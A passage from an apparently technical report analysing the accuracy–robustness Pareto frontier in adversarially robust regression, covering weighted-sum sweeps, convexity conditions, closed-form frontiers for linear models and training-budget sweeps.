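Neither $w_1$ nor $w_2$ can be negative, because $G$ extends without limit to the right and upwards. If $w_1$ were negative, for example, the left-hand side would fall without limit as $s$ grows. Therefore $\theta^*$ minimises $w_1\mathsf{SR}+w_2\mathsf{AR}$ over all permitted models. If $w_2$ is positive, dividing by it and setting $\lambda=w_1/w_2$ gives the familiar weighted sum. If $w_2$ is zero, the line is vertical and $\theta^*$ minimises $\mathsf{SR}$.

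This proves the theorem: when both risks are convex, every Pareto-optimal model either minimises $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\mathsf{AR}$ for some finite $\lambda\ge 0$ or minimises $\mathsf{SR}$ itself.

The line is called a supporting line, and its slope is $-\lambda$. So if the sweep found a model at weight $\lambda$, any model whose standard risk is one unit lower has adversarial risk at least $\lambda$ units higher.

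### What "almost all" leaves out

A sweep over finite $\lambda$ can miss only models that minimise $\mathsf{SR}$. $\mathsf{SR}$ is strictly convex if the convexity inequality is strict for every mixture that gives positive weight to each of two different models. In that case it has at most one minimiser, so the sweep misses at most one model. For a linear model with squared error, $\mathsf{SR}$ is strictly convex unless some weighted combination of the input coordinates is always zero.

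Even without strict convexity, the sweep misses at most one point of the frontier. Two Pareto-optimal models that both minimise $\mathsf{SR}$ also have the same adversarial risk, since otherwise the one with lower adversarial risk would dominate the other.

A one-parameter example shows that the missing model can be real. Let $f_1(\theta)=\theta^2$ stand in for standard risk and $f_2(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2$ for adversarial risk. (These are not the risks of an actual model, since $f_2$ is sometimes below $f_1$, but the theorem needs only convexity.) Setting the derivative of $\lambda f_1+f_2$ to zero gives

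$$\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The sweep returns $\theta=1$ at $\lambda=0$, $\theta=0.5$ at $\lambda=1$ and $\theta=0.01$ at $\lambda=99$. It never returns $\theta=0$, which is also Pareto-optimal because no other model has $f_1=0$. The frontier becomes vertical as it approaches that model's pair, $(0,1)$, and no finite $\lambda$ gives a vertical line.

The same thing happens in regression whenever there is a trade-off. The argument worked out here starts from the least-squares model $\theta_0$, which minimises $\mathsf{SR}$. If some other model $\theta_1$ has lower adversarial risk, then by convexity, moving a small fraction $h$ of the way from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ lowers adversarial risk by at least $h\,(\mathsf{AR}(\theta_0)-\mathsf{AR}(\theta_1))$. Standard risk rises only in proportion to $h^2$, because squared error is flat at its minimum. However large $\lambda$ is, the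 fall outweighs the rise when $h$ is small enough, so $\theta_0$ never minimises the weighted sum.

Javanmard and colleagues' formula confirms this. In their setting, the minimiser at weight $\lambda$ is $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$, where $\theta_0$ is the parameter vector that generated the data and $\gamma$ is positive for every finite $\lambda$ and positive budget. No finite weight therefore gives $\theta_0$ itself, so their claim to find "all" Pareto-optimal points is wrong for that one model. Mehrabi and colleagues also define their curve by $\lambda\ge 0$, but they treat $\theta_0$ as the case $\lambda=\infty$ when they discuss where the curve starts.

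Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, argued that omitted models of this kind are hardly worth having. He called a Pareto-optimal choice properly efficient if the gain on one criterion per unit lost on another is bounded. In the example, moving from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=h$ lowers $f_2$ by $2h-h^2$ and raises $f_1$ by $h^2$. At $h=0.01$ the gain is 199 times the loss, and the ratio grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, so $\theta=0$ is not properly efficient. Geoffrion proved that, for convex problems, strictly positive weights find exactly the properly efficient choices. Anyone who puts some value on robustness would move at least slightly away from the least-squares model. That model still matters to someone who requires the lowest possible standard risk and uses robustness only to break ties.

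A sweep can also get as close to the missing point as anyone likes. Write $\theta_\lambda$ for the model it returns at weight $\lambda$. Since $\theta_\lambda$ has a weighted sum no larger than that of $\theta_0$, rearranging gives

$$\mathsf{SR}(\theta_\lambda)-\mathsf{SR}(\theta_0)\ \le\ \frac{\mathsf{AR}(\theta_0)-\mathsf{AR}(\theta_\lambda)}{\lambda}\ \le\ \frac{\mathsf{AR}(\theta_0)}{\lambda}.$$

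The last inequality holds because squared error is never negative. At $\lambda=1000$, the excess standard risk is at most a thousandth of the least-squares model's adversarial risk.

Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved more generally in 1953 that, for a closed convex set of outcomes, every Pareto-optimal outcome is the limit of outcomes that strictly positive weights can find. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that the reverse holds for two objectives, so a limit of such outcomes is always Pareto-optimal. With three objectives, the reverse can fail. The paper describes a solid on which a sequence of these weighted optima approaches a point that another point matches on two objectives and beats on the third. So when a second kind of attack is added as a third risk, the limit of a sweep over weights may not be Pareto-optimal.

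### Minimisers that are not Pareto-optimal

Minimising $\mathsf{SR}$ alone can recover the missing model, but it puts zero weight on adversarial risk, so the result may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, let $f_1(\theta)=\max(0,|\theta|-1)$ stand in for standard risk and $f_2(\theta)=(\theta-2)^2$ for adversarial risk. Every $\theta$ from $-1$ to $1$ minimises $f_1$, with $f_1=0$. Over that range $f_2$ falls from 9 to 1, so of these minimisers only $\theta=1$ is Pareto-optimal. A solver that minimises $f_1$ alone could return any of them, including $\theta=-1$.

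The other minimisers of $f_1$ are weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no model has both risks lower. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states more generally that minimising a sum with non-negative weights always gives a weakly Pareto-optimal solution. The stronger guarantee in the first section needed a positive $\lambda$, so at $\lambda=0$ a solver may return a minimiser of $\mathsf{AR}$ with needlessly high standard risk. This can't happen if the minimiser is unique, because a model with lower standard risk and no higher adversarial risk would be another minimiser.

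Ties are easy to produce in regression. Suppose a data set contains the same measurement twice, so that $x=(z,z)$, and $y$ is $2z$ plus noise. Standard risk depends only on $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so both $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ minimise it. Against a Euclidean attack, $(1,1)$ is better because its length is about 1.41 instead of 2. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the relevant norm is the sum of absolute values, which is 2 for both. Both models are then Pareto-optimal, as is every mixture of them, and they all have the same standard and adversarial risk.

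The remedy is to minimise $\mathsf{SR}$ first, and then choose the model with the lowest $\mathsf{AR}$ among the minimisers. In the one-parameter example this gives $\theta=1$. The other end of the frontier requires minimising $\mathsf{AR}$ first and then $\mathsf{SR}$. Che and colleagues prove that the Pareto-optimal points of any closed convex set are exactly those found by a sequence of this kind whose last stage puts positive weight on every objective.

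By the theorem, minimisers of $\mathsf{SR}$ *may* need an infinite weight, but a missing endpoint doesn't always require one. In the example with $f_1=\max(0,|\theta|-1)$, the weighted sum $\lambda f_1+f_2$ is minimised at exactly $\theta=1$ for every $\lambda\ge 2$, because $f_1$ rises with slope 1 as soon as $\theta$ passes 1, whereas a squared error starts to rise with slope zero.

### Straight stretches of the frontier

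A weight can also have many minimisers that are all Pareto-optimal. Take absolute error instead of squared error, a single data point with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and an adversary who may move $x$ by up to 2. The standard risk is $|1-\theta|$ and the adversarial risk is $|1-\theta|+2|\theta|$. The Pareto-optimal models are those with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, where

$$\mathsf{SR}(\theta)=1-\theta,\qquad \mathsf{AR}(\theta)=1+\theta.$$

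The frontier is therefore the straight line from $(0,2)$ to $(1,1)$. The weighted sum is $\lambda+1+(1-\lambda)\theta$. The minimiser is $\theta=0$ if $\lambda$ is below 1 and $\theta=1$ if $\lambda$ is above 1. At $\lambda=1$, every model on the frontier has the same sum, 2.

The theorem holds here, since each of these models minimises some weighted sum, but a solver normally returns only one minimiser per weight. A sweep over a thousand values of $\lambda$ would find the two ends and, if the list included exactly 1, at most one more model. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) calls the points inside such a stretch "supported nonextreme", to distinguish them from the corners and from points that minimise no weighted sum.

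When both risks are convex, averaging parameters fills in the stretch. Suppose that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both minimise the weighted sum at the same positive $\lambda$, and let $\theta_t$ be a mixture of them. By convexity, each risk of $\theta_t$ is at most the same mixture of the risks of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If either risk were strictly lower than that, the weighted sum at $\theta_t$ would be below its minimum, which is impossible. The risk pairs of the averaged models therefore lie exactly on the line between the two ends. Joining the ends with a straight line is correct here, despite the first section's warning about doing this for a sweep, because both ends minimise the same weighted sum and the risks are convex.

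The problem usually doesn't arise with squared error. If $\mathsf{SR}$ is strictly convex, then $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\mathsf{AR}$ is too for every positive $\lambda$. Each weighted sum therefore has at most one minimiser, and the frontier has no straight segments.

### Why a dent hides models from every weight

If $G$ isn't convex, the frontier can have a dent, and the models inside the dent are unsupported. The textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* explains this geometrically. All pairs with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on the line $\lambda s+a=c$. Lowering $c$ moves the line down and to the left without changing its slope, and the minimisers are the models it touches last. A line through a model inside the dent also cuts through the region on one side or the other, so some other model has a smaller weighted sum.

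Model B from the first section, which no weight selects, sits in such a dent at $(2,9.5)$. The segment from A at $(1,11)$ to C at $(3,7)$ contains the pair $(1.95,\,9.1)$, which is lower than B in both coordinates, so its weighted sum is lower than B's for every $\lambda\ge 0$. That sum is a mixture of A's sum and C's sum, so at least one of those two is no higher. At every weight, then, A or C has a lower weighted sum than B. Neussel and Stein quote a theorem that includes the converse, that a point is unsupported only if a mixture of other Pareto-optimal points is lower in every coordinate. This holds provided that every point that is not Pareto-optimal is dominated by one that is.

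Engineers have known about this limitation for decades. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997) with observing that no choice of weights leads to a Pareto-optimal point that lacks a supporting line (or a supporting plane, with more than two objectives).

In the worst case, the whole frontier is concave. Let $f_1(\theta)=\sqrt{|\theta|}$ and $f_2(\theta)=\sqrt{|\theta-1|}$. The Pareto-optimal models are again those with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and since $f_1^2+f_2^2=1$ on that range, the frontier is a quarter of a circle around the origin. At $\lambda=1$, the model $\theta=0.5$ has a weighted sum of about 1.41, while both ends have a sum of 1. The line of slope $-1$ touches the circle at $\theta=0.5$, but the sum there is the largest on the frontier, not the smallest. A sweep returns $\theta=1$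 for $\lambda$ below 1 and $\theta=0$ for $\lambda$ above 1, but no model between them, however fine the grid of weights. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that weighted sums find only the extreme solutions whenever the frontier is concave.

These two functions are the fourth roots of $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-1)^2$, the pair for which the sweep missed only one model. Taking roots doesn't change how either risk ranks the models, so the Pareto-optimal models are the same. But now the sweep misses all except two of them. Whether a model is unsupported therefore depends on the scale on which one measures the risks. Neussel and Stein determine which changes of scale are safe. Among smooth, strictly increasing rescalings of each objective, those guaranteed to keep every supported point supported are exactly the convex ones. Squaring a non-negative risk is safe in this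 sense, whereas taking its root can create a dent. (Rescaling can also be used in the other direction, to bring hidden models within reach, which a later section takes up along with other ways of combining the risks.)

### Convex risks are sufficient but not necessary

As the first section noted, $G$ can be convex even when the risks are not. The supporting-line proof needs only the convexity of $G$, and the exact condition for that follows from the definition:

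*$G$ is convex if and only if, for any two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1, some model $\theta_3$ has standard risk at most $t\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta_2)$ and adversarial risk at most $t\,\mathsf{AR}(\theta_1)+(1-t)\,\mathsf{AR}(\theta_2)$.*

If $G$ is convex, it contains every mixture of the risk pairs of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so by the definition of $G$ some model $\theta_3$ matches or beats each mixture. Conversely, if such a $\theta_3$ always exists, it can replace $\theta_t$ in the proof that $G$ is convex. When the risks are convex, the mixture of the parameters always works as $\theta_3$, but so does any other model that matches or beats the mixed risks, even if its parameters look nothing like those of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

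A very small network shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies its single input by $u$ and then by $v$, so it predicts $uvx$, and take squared error with one data point, $x=1$ and $y=1$. The settings $(u,v)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both fit the point perfectly, but their average, $(0,0)$, predicts zero and has a standard risk of 1, so $\mathsf{SR}$ is not convex in the parameters. With a budget of 0.1, the adversarial risk is 0.01 at the two good settings and 1 at their average, so $\mathsf{AR}$ isn't convex either. But the network can compute exactly the same functions as a linear model with $\theta=uv$. Only the parameters have changed, as with the substitution $\theta=u^3$ in the first section, so $G$ is convex and the theorem applies in full.

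But the theorem concerns global minimisers, which are harder to find when the risks are non-convex. In this network, both risks have zero gradient at $(0,0)$, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, whatever the weight. A sweep over weights can therefore miss a supported model because the solver failed, even if the frontier is convex.

A sweep can find every Pareto-optimal model even when $G$ is not convex. Suppose a class contains only models A, C and E from the first section. Each has the lowest weighted sum at some $\lambda$, so all three are supported, but $G$ is not convex because it has a notch between each pair of neighbours.

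Mehrabi and colleagues base their theorem for classifiers on the fact that supporting lines characterise the frontier of a convex set. They get the convexity from a claim that zero-one error is convex in $\theta$. It isn't, so their proof fails. Their conclusion could still be true, and refuting it requires finding a Pareto-optimal classifier that no weight selects.

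## Tracing the frontier for linear regression

For linear regression with squared error, one can carry out the whole procedure exactly. Both risks are convex at every budget, adversarial risk has a closed formula, and minimising a weighted sum reduces to solving for a single number. This section assumes unlimited data until the discussion of training budgets.

### How the Wasserstein adversary spends its budget

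The formula $\mathsf{AR}(\theta)=(\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$ from the first section is for a Wasserstein adversary with the Euclidean norm. Mehrabi and colleagues prove it by duality. They replace the adversary's budget with a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of squared distance, so the adversary may move every data point any distance but incurs a larger penalty for moving it farther.

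Take a point with error $e=y-x^{\mathsf T}\theta$. As with a norm-bounded attack, the worst move of length $r$ adds $r\|\theta\|$ to the size of the error. After paying, the adversary is left with

$$(|e|+r\|\theta\|)^2-\kappa r^2.$$

If $\kappa$ is below $\|\theta\|^2$, this grows without limit as $r$ grows. If $\kappa$ is above $\|\theta\|^2$, the best distance is $r=|e|\,\|\theta\|/(\kappa-\|\theta\|^2)$, and the adversary is left with $\kappa e^2/(\kappa-\|\theta\|^2)$. Averaging over the data turns $e^2$ into $\mathsf{SR}(\theta)$. Duality then says that adversarial risk is the value at the price least favourable to the adversary, once we credit it with the cost of its budget:

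$$\mathsf{AR}(\theta)=\min_{\kappa>\|\theta\|^2}\left\{\kappa\varepsilon^2+\frac{\kappa\,\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}{\kappa-\|\theta\|^2}\right\}.$$

The minimum is at $\kappa=\|\theta\|^2+\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}/\varepsilon$, and substituting this price gives the formula.

At that value, the best distance simplifies to $r=\varepsilon|e|/\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}$, so the adversary moves each point in proportion to its error. This is why it did not move the perfectly fitted point in the first section's two-point example. Knowing the best attack also gives a shorter proof, derived for this report. By the triangle inequality, no permitted attack can raise the root-mean-square error by more than $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, and the proportional attack raises it by exactly that much.

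A norm-bounded adversary can't shift budget towards the badly fitted points. By the closed form in the second section, its risk is the average of $(|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$, which involves the mean absolute error. For Gaussian errors this is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the root-mean-square error, and Javanmard and colleagues obtain

$$\mathsf{AR}(\theta)=\mathsf{SR}(\theta)+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}.$$

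(They also divide both risks by the number of parameters, which doesn't matter here.) The Wasserstein formula, multiplied out, is the same except that the factor 0.80 becomes 1, and it holds without a Gaussian assumption.

### The minimiser at each weight

Write $v=\mathbb{E}[yx]$, $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\mathsf T}]$ and $\sigma_y^2=\mathbb{E}[y^2]$. Standard risk is then $\sigma_y^2-2v^{\mathsf T}\theta+\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta$, and for the Wasserstein adversary the weighted sum is

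$$\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\mathsf{AR}=(1+\lambda)\,\mathsf{SR}+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}}+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2.$$

The norm has a kink at $\theta=0$, so the zero model, which predicts 0 for every input, needs separate treatment. Everywhere else a minimiser must have zero gradient. With $A=\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}(\theta)}/\|\theta\|$, that condition rearranges to

$$\theta_\lambda=(\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}v,\qquad \gamma=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon A}{1+\lambda+\varepsilon/A}.$$

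For a fixed $\gamma$, this is the ridge regression solution with penalty $\gamma$. But $\gamma$ depends on $A$, which depends on the solution, so we must find $\gamma$ and the solution together as a fixed point. Mehrabi and colleagues prove that the minimiser is either zero or a ridge solution of this kind.

Their theorem doesn't say when the answer is zero, but convexity settles it. (The next few lines are worked out here.) Take a small step of length $h$ from the zero model in a direction $u$ of length one. To first order, the weighted sum changes by $2h\big(\varepsilon\sigma_y-(1+\lambda)v^{\mathsf T}u\big)$. If no direction makes this negative, a convex function can't be lower anywhere else. The most promising direction is that of $v$, so the zero model minimises the weighted sum exactly when

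$$(1+\lambda)\|v\|\le\varepsilon\sigma_y.$$

For the norm-bounded adversary with independent features of equal variance (isotropic features, $\Sigma=I$), the solution is the model $\theta_0/(1+\gamma)$ from Javanmard and colleagues, quoted in the previous section. Their equation for $\gamma$ differs from the one above only in the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. They leave out the case where the minimiser is zero. By the same small-step argument, this happens when $(1+\lambda)\|v\|\le\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon\sigma_y$, and their equation then has no finite solution. The omission doesn't affect the frontier they plot, because the budget of 0.5 used there is too small for the zero model to appear.

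### A frontier in numbers

Suppose that $y=x^{\mathsf T}\theta_0+w$ with isotropic features, noise $w$ of variance $\sigma^2=1$, $\|\theta_0\|=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Every frontier model then has the form $\theta=t\theta_0$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Standard risk is $1+(1-t)^2$, and the Wasserstein adversarial risk is $(\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}}+t)^2$. To find the weight that selects a given $t$, set the derivative of the weighted sum to zero:

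$$\lambda=\frac{(s+t)(s-1+t)}{s(1-t)},\qquad s=\sqrt{1+(1-t)^2}.$$

The last two columns repeat the calculation for the norm-bounded adversary with Gaussian data.

| $t$ | SR | AR, Wasserstein | $\lambda$ | AR, norm-bounded | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | infinite | 3.60 | infinite |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.17 | 5.40 | 2.86 | 4.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 1.79 | 2.39 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 2.12 | 0.50 |
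| 0 | 2 | 2 | any up to 0.41 | 2 | any up to 0.13 |

The two adversaries pick out the same family of models but attach different weights to them.

Even steps in $\lambda$ give uneven steps along the frontier. For the Wasserstein adversary, going from $\lambda=0$ to $\lambda=1$ moves $t$ from 0 to 0.33, while going from 9 to 10 moves it by only 0.014. The whole-number weights from 0 to 10 reach only $t=0.84$, where adversarial risk is 3.44. They miss the stretch from 3.44 to 4, which is more than a quarter of the range of adversarial risk. At the other end, the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all return the zero model.

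There is an easier way to sweep, again worked out here, which is to choose $\gamma$ and calculate $\lambda$ afterwards. For any positive $\gamma$, compute the ridge solution and its $A$, and solve the fixed-point equation for the weight:

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon A}{\gamma}-1-\frac{\varepsilon}{A}.$$

If the result is non-negative, the ridge solution minimises that weighted sum, because any point where a convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum. If the result is negative, the model has shrunk past the most robust one and should be discarded. In the example, $\gamma=1$ gives $t=0.5$, $A=\sqrt5$ and $\lambda=1.79$, as in the table. The method requires no iteration and allows any spacing between models.

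Choosing $\gamma$ first also avoids an iteration that can diverge. The obvious way to solve for $\gamma$ at a given $\lambda$ is to guess a value, compute $A$, update $\gamma$ and repeat. With $\lambda=0.2$ and a first guess of 1, the successive values are 1.96, 3.08 and 4.38, and they keep growing without bound. This growth is correct, because the minimiser is the zero model, which a ridge regression reaches only with an infinite penalty.

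### What a strong adversary does

Setting $\lambda=0$ in the condition for the zero model, with isotropic features, gives the budget at which the most robust linear model is the one that ignores its input:

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\|\theta_0\|^2}}.$$

In the example, the threshold is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. One could reasonably call an adversary with a smaller budget weak and one with a larger budget strong. Below the threshold, the most robust model has $t=1-\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. At the threshold and for all larger budgets, it has $t=0$.

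The next table follows the Wasserstein frontier of the example as the budget grows, giving each end as a pair (SR, AR).

| $\varepsilon$ | Least-squares end | Most robust end | Weights that return the zero model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 1.21) | (1.01, 1.20) | none |
| 0.5 | (1, 2.25) | (1.33, 1.87) | none |
| 1 | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | 0 to 0.41 |
| 2 | (1, 9) | (2, 2) | 0 to 1.83 |
| 10 | (1, 121) | (2, 2) | 0 to 13.14 |

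The convexity argument holds for every value in the table. At $\varepsilon=10$ the frontier is still convex and still runs through every $t$ from 0 to 1, and each model except $\theta_0$ can still be found with some finite weight. But the useful weights are in a different range. A sweep from 0 to 10 would return the zero model every time, and a reader might conclude that no compromise exists. Reaching the halfway model, $t=0.5$, takes a weight of about 117.

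So a strong adversary can make a badly chosen grid of weights useless, even though weighted sums can still find every Pareto-optimal model. The frontier meets its right-hand end at an angle instead of flattening out, so lines of many different slopes can touch it at that corner, and the corresponding weights all give the same model.

Mehrabi and colleagues plot the same effect of the budget for ten isotropic features. When the budget is small, the two risks are close and the frontier is short. The frontier lengthens as the budget grows. They also vary the number of features, drawing each coefficient of $\theta_0$ from a distribution with variance 1/40. The curves differ only because $\theta_0$ gets longer as features are added, since with isotropic features both risks depend on $\theta_0$ only through its length.

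Correlation between features has a less obvious effect. Mehrabi and colleagues give features $i$ and $j$ the correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$, so neighbouring features are the most correlated, and keep $\varepsilon=1$. All the curves start from the same point, since the model $\theta_0$ has standard risk $\sigma^2$ and adversarial risk $(\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|)^2$ whatever the correlation. At the right-hand end, where $\lambda=0$, both risks rise as $\rho$ goes from small to moderate values, then start to fall as $\rho$ increases further.

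The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the zero model suggests one possible cause. Its standard and adversarial risks both equal the variance of $y$, $\sigma^2+\theta_0^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta_0$, which correlation can raise or lower depending on the signs of the coefficients. Suppose there are three features, with $\theta_0=(2,2,-1)/3$ and noise variance 1. The variance of $y$ is then $2+\tfrac49\rho(1-\rho)$, which rises until $\rho=0.5$ and then falls. For moderate $\rho$, the positive correlation between the first two features dominates, but as $\rho$ approaches 1, the third feature cancels more of their effect. In this example the zero model is still the most robust at $\rho=0.7$, so the end of the frontier has already begun to move back by then.

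### General norms and approximate frontiers

Once the adversary measures perturbations in some other norm, frontier models need not be ridge solutions, and exact formulas for them are harder to get. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, settle for answers that are right up to a constant factor. (The paper is the published version of *Robust Linear Regression*, which the first section mentioned.) They assume Gaussian features with any covariance $\Sigma$ and a norm-bounded adversary with any norm. The exact adversarial risk is then Javanmard and colleagues' formula with the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ in place of the Euclidean one. Dohmatob and Scetbon replace it with

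$$\overline{\mathsf{AR}}(\theta)=\mathsf{SR}(\theta)+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

which drops the awkward cross term. The true risk is at least this large and at most $1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.80$ times as large.

The substitute makes the weighted sum very simple. Minimising $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}+\overline{\mathsf{AR}}$ is the same as minimising

$$\mathsf{SR}(\theta)+\mu\|\theta\|_*^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\lambda}.$$

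As $\lambda$ falls from infinity to 0, the penalty $\mu$ rises from 0 to $\varepsilon^2$. The approximate frontier is therefore a path of penalised regressions with an explicit penalty, and tracing it doesn't require solving a fixed-point equation. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, and the penalty sets small coefficients to zero. With isotropic features, $\theta_0=(1,0.2)$ and $\mu=1$, the solution is $(0.5,0)$. A Euclidean attack with the same $\mu$ would halve both coefficients.

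With a Euclidean attack, the approximate and exact frontiers both consist of ridge solutions, so they can differ only in where they stop. In the running example, the approximate frontier stops too early, at $\mu=1$ (equivalently $t=0.5$), where the norm-bounded adversarial risk is 2.39. The exact frontier continues to $t=0$ and a risk of 2. The approximation can also continue too far. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1 and a budget of 0.5, it continues to $t=0.8$, where standard risk is 0.05 and adversarial risk is 0.353. Both risks are lower at $t=0.93$, where they are 0.015 and 0.322. These two comparisons were calculated for this report. They are consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the approximation is within a constant factor of the best adversarial risk.

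A tighter substitute is $(\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$, the Wasserstein formula with the dual norm. It is never below the norm-bounded risk and at most $2/(1+\sqrt{2/\pi})\approx1.11$ times as large. Dohmatob and Scetbon's algebra proves this, but they state the constant for a different expression, $\sigma^2+(\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}-\sigma^2}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$, for which it can fail when there is noise. For $\theta_0$ in the running example, that expression gives 2, while the true risk is 3.60. The constant already appeared in their earlier paper, *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-Descent, Early-Stopping, and Beyond* (2023), which gives, for any norm, an estimator whose adversarial risk is within a factor of 1.1124 of the best possible, given unlimited data.

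The simpler formulas are mainly useful for showing which problems have a serious trade-off. Dohmatob and Scetbon ask how low adversarial risk can go among models whose excess standard risk is at most a given fraction of the variance of the signal $x^{\mathsf T}\theta_0$. They find what they call a "free lunch" threshold, equal to the excess standard risk of the penalised model with $\mu=\varepsilon^2$. If at least that much excess is allowed, some model matches the best adversarial risk of any linear model, up to a constant factor. Below the threshold, extra accuracy may require giving up some robustness.

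The size of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on how the signal is spread over the features. In one family of problems, the variance of the $k$-th feature falls like $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, and the squared coefficient of $\theta_0$ on that feature falls like $k^{-\delta}$. If $\delta>1$, $\theta_0$ is as robust to small Euclidean attacks as any model, up to a constant, so accuracy and robustness are compatible. If $\delta\le 1$, accurate models can be badly non-robust to such attacks even though robust models exist.

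Suppose there are 10,000 features with $\beta=2$. If the squared coefficients are exactly $k^{-1/2}$, the squared length of $\theta_0$ is about 199, although the signal's variance is only 1.34. An attack with budget 0.1, which is small compared with the typical input length of about 1.3, then adds at least $0.01\times199=1.99$ to the risk of $\theta_0$. Always predicting zero adds only 1.34 to the noise variance, so it does better under attack than the true model. The long tail of weak features contributes almost nothing to accuracy but gives the attacker thousands of directions to push in. If the squared coefficients are $k^{-2}$ instead, the squared length is 1.64 and the same term is only 0.016.

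The same thing can happen with an $\ell_\infty$ attack on isotropic features. If the coefficients of $\theta_0$ are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, their sum grows like the logarithm of the number of features. An attack whose budget shrinks like one over that logarithm still does constant damage to $\theta_0$. But as the number of features grows and the noise vanishes, the best model's adversarial risk goes to zero. Dohmatob and Scetbon's simulations agreed with these predictions, using 10,000 features in the polynomial case and 400 in the others.

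Results that hold only up to a constant can hide important differences, though. In the running example, the norm-bounded adversarial risk falls from 3.60 to 2 along the frontier, a factor of 1.80. Under this theory, $\theta_0$ and the zero model count as equally robust. That difference would matter to an engineer choosing between them, who therefore needs the exact frontier.

### Varying the training budget instead of the weight

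Most people who train robust models minimise adversarial risk alone and vary the budget of the adversary they train against, rather than sweeping $\lambda$. Javanmard and colleagues study this approach for isotropic Gaussian features. They train models with many different budgets, then test them all against an adversary with a budget of 0.5. Training with a budget of zero is ordinary least squares, and larger budgets give more conservative models.

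With unlimited data, the two sweeps find the same models. Javanmard and colleagues prove that for every $\lambda\ge0$ some training budget gives the same pair of risks in this limit. This report's explanation is that both closed formulas for adversarial risk depend on the model only through $\mathsf{SR}$ and $\|\theta\|$, and increase with each. So for any weight or budget, the minimiser has the lowest standard risk possible for its norm. The models with this property are the ridge solutions, which form a single path from $\theta_0$ to zero. Raising the training budget from 0 to the test budget moves along this path from $\theta_0$ to the most robust model. This part of the path is the whole frontier, including $\theta_0$, which no finite weight returns.

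The training budget is also more convenient to vary than the weight. In the running example with a Wasserstein adversary, the five models in the first table come from training budgets of 0, 0.24, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.71, which correspond to weights of infinity, 5.40, 1.79, 0.80 and 0.41.

But the equivalence depends on the closed formulas. If the errors aren't Gaussian, norm-bounded adversarial risk involves the mean absolute error, which is no longer a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{\mathsf{SR}}$. Two models with the same standard risk and the same length can then have different adversarial risks, and a sweep over budgets may produce models that aren't on the frontier. The convexity argument for weighted sums doesn't depend on the closed formulas.

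With limited data, trained models fall short of the frontier. Javanmard and colleagues let the number of data points $n$ and the number of parameters $p$ grow together at a fixed ratio, which reduced calculating both risks to an optimisation over five numbers. The predicted curves closely matched the results of gradient descent on simulated data with 1,000 parameters. As $n/p$ grows, the curves approach the frontier.

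With fewer data points than parameters, raising the training budget from zero at first lowers standard risk, because the adversary acts as a penalty that stops the model from fitting noise. If the parameter vector also gets shorter, as one would expect from a penalty, adversarial risk falls too. Ordinary least squares is then worse on both risks than a model trained with a small budget, so it is not an end of the trade-off curve. At ten data points per parameter, the benefit has nearly gone, and standard risk is almost flat at a budget of zero and then rises.

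### Reaching the minimiser by gradient descent

Convexity rules out bad local minima, but stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each new data point, can still have trouble reaching the minimiser. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses this method for Gaussian data with very many features. For adversarial least squares, it shows that the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that adapt during training. Both depend on the length of the parameters divided by the root-mean-square error, which is $1/A$ in the notation above.

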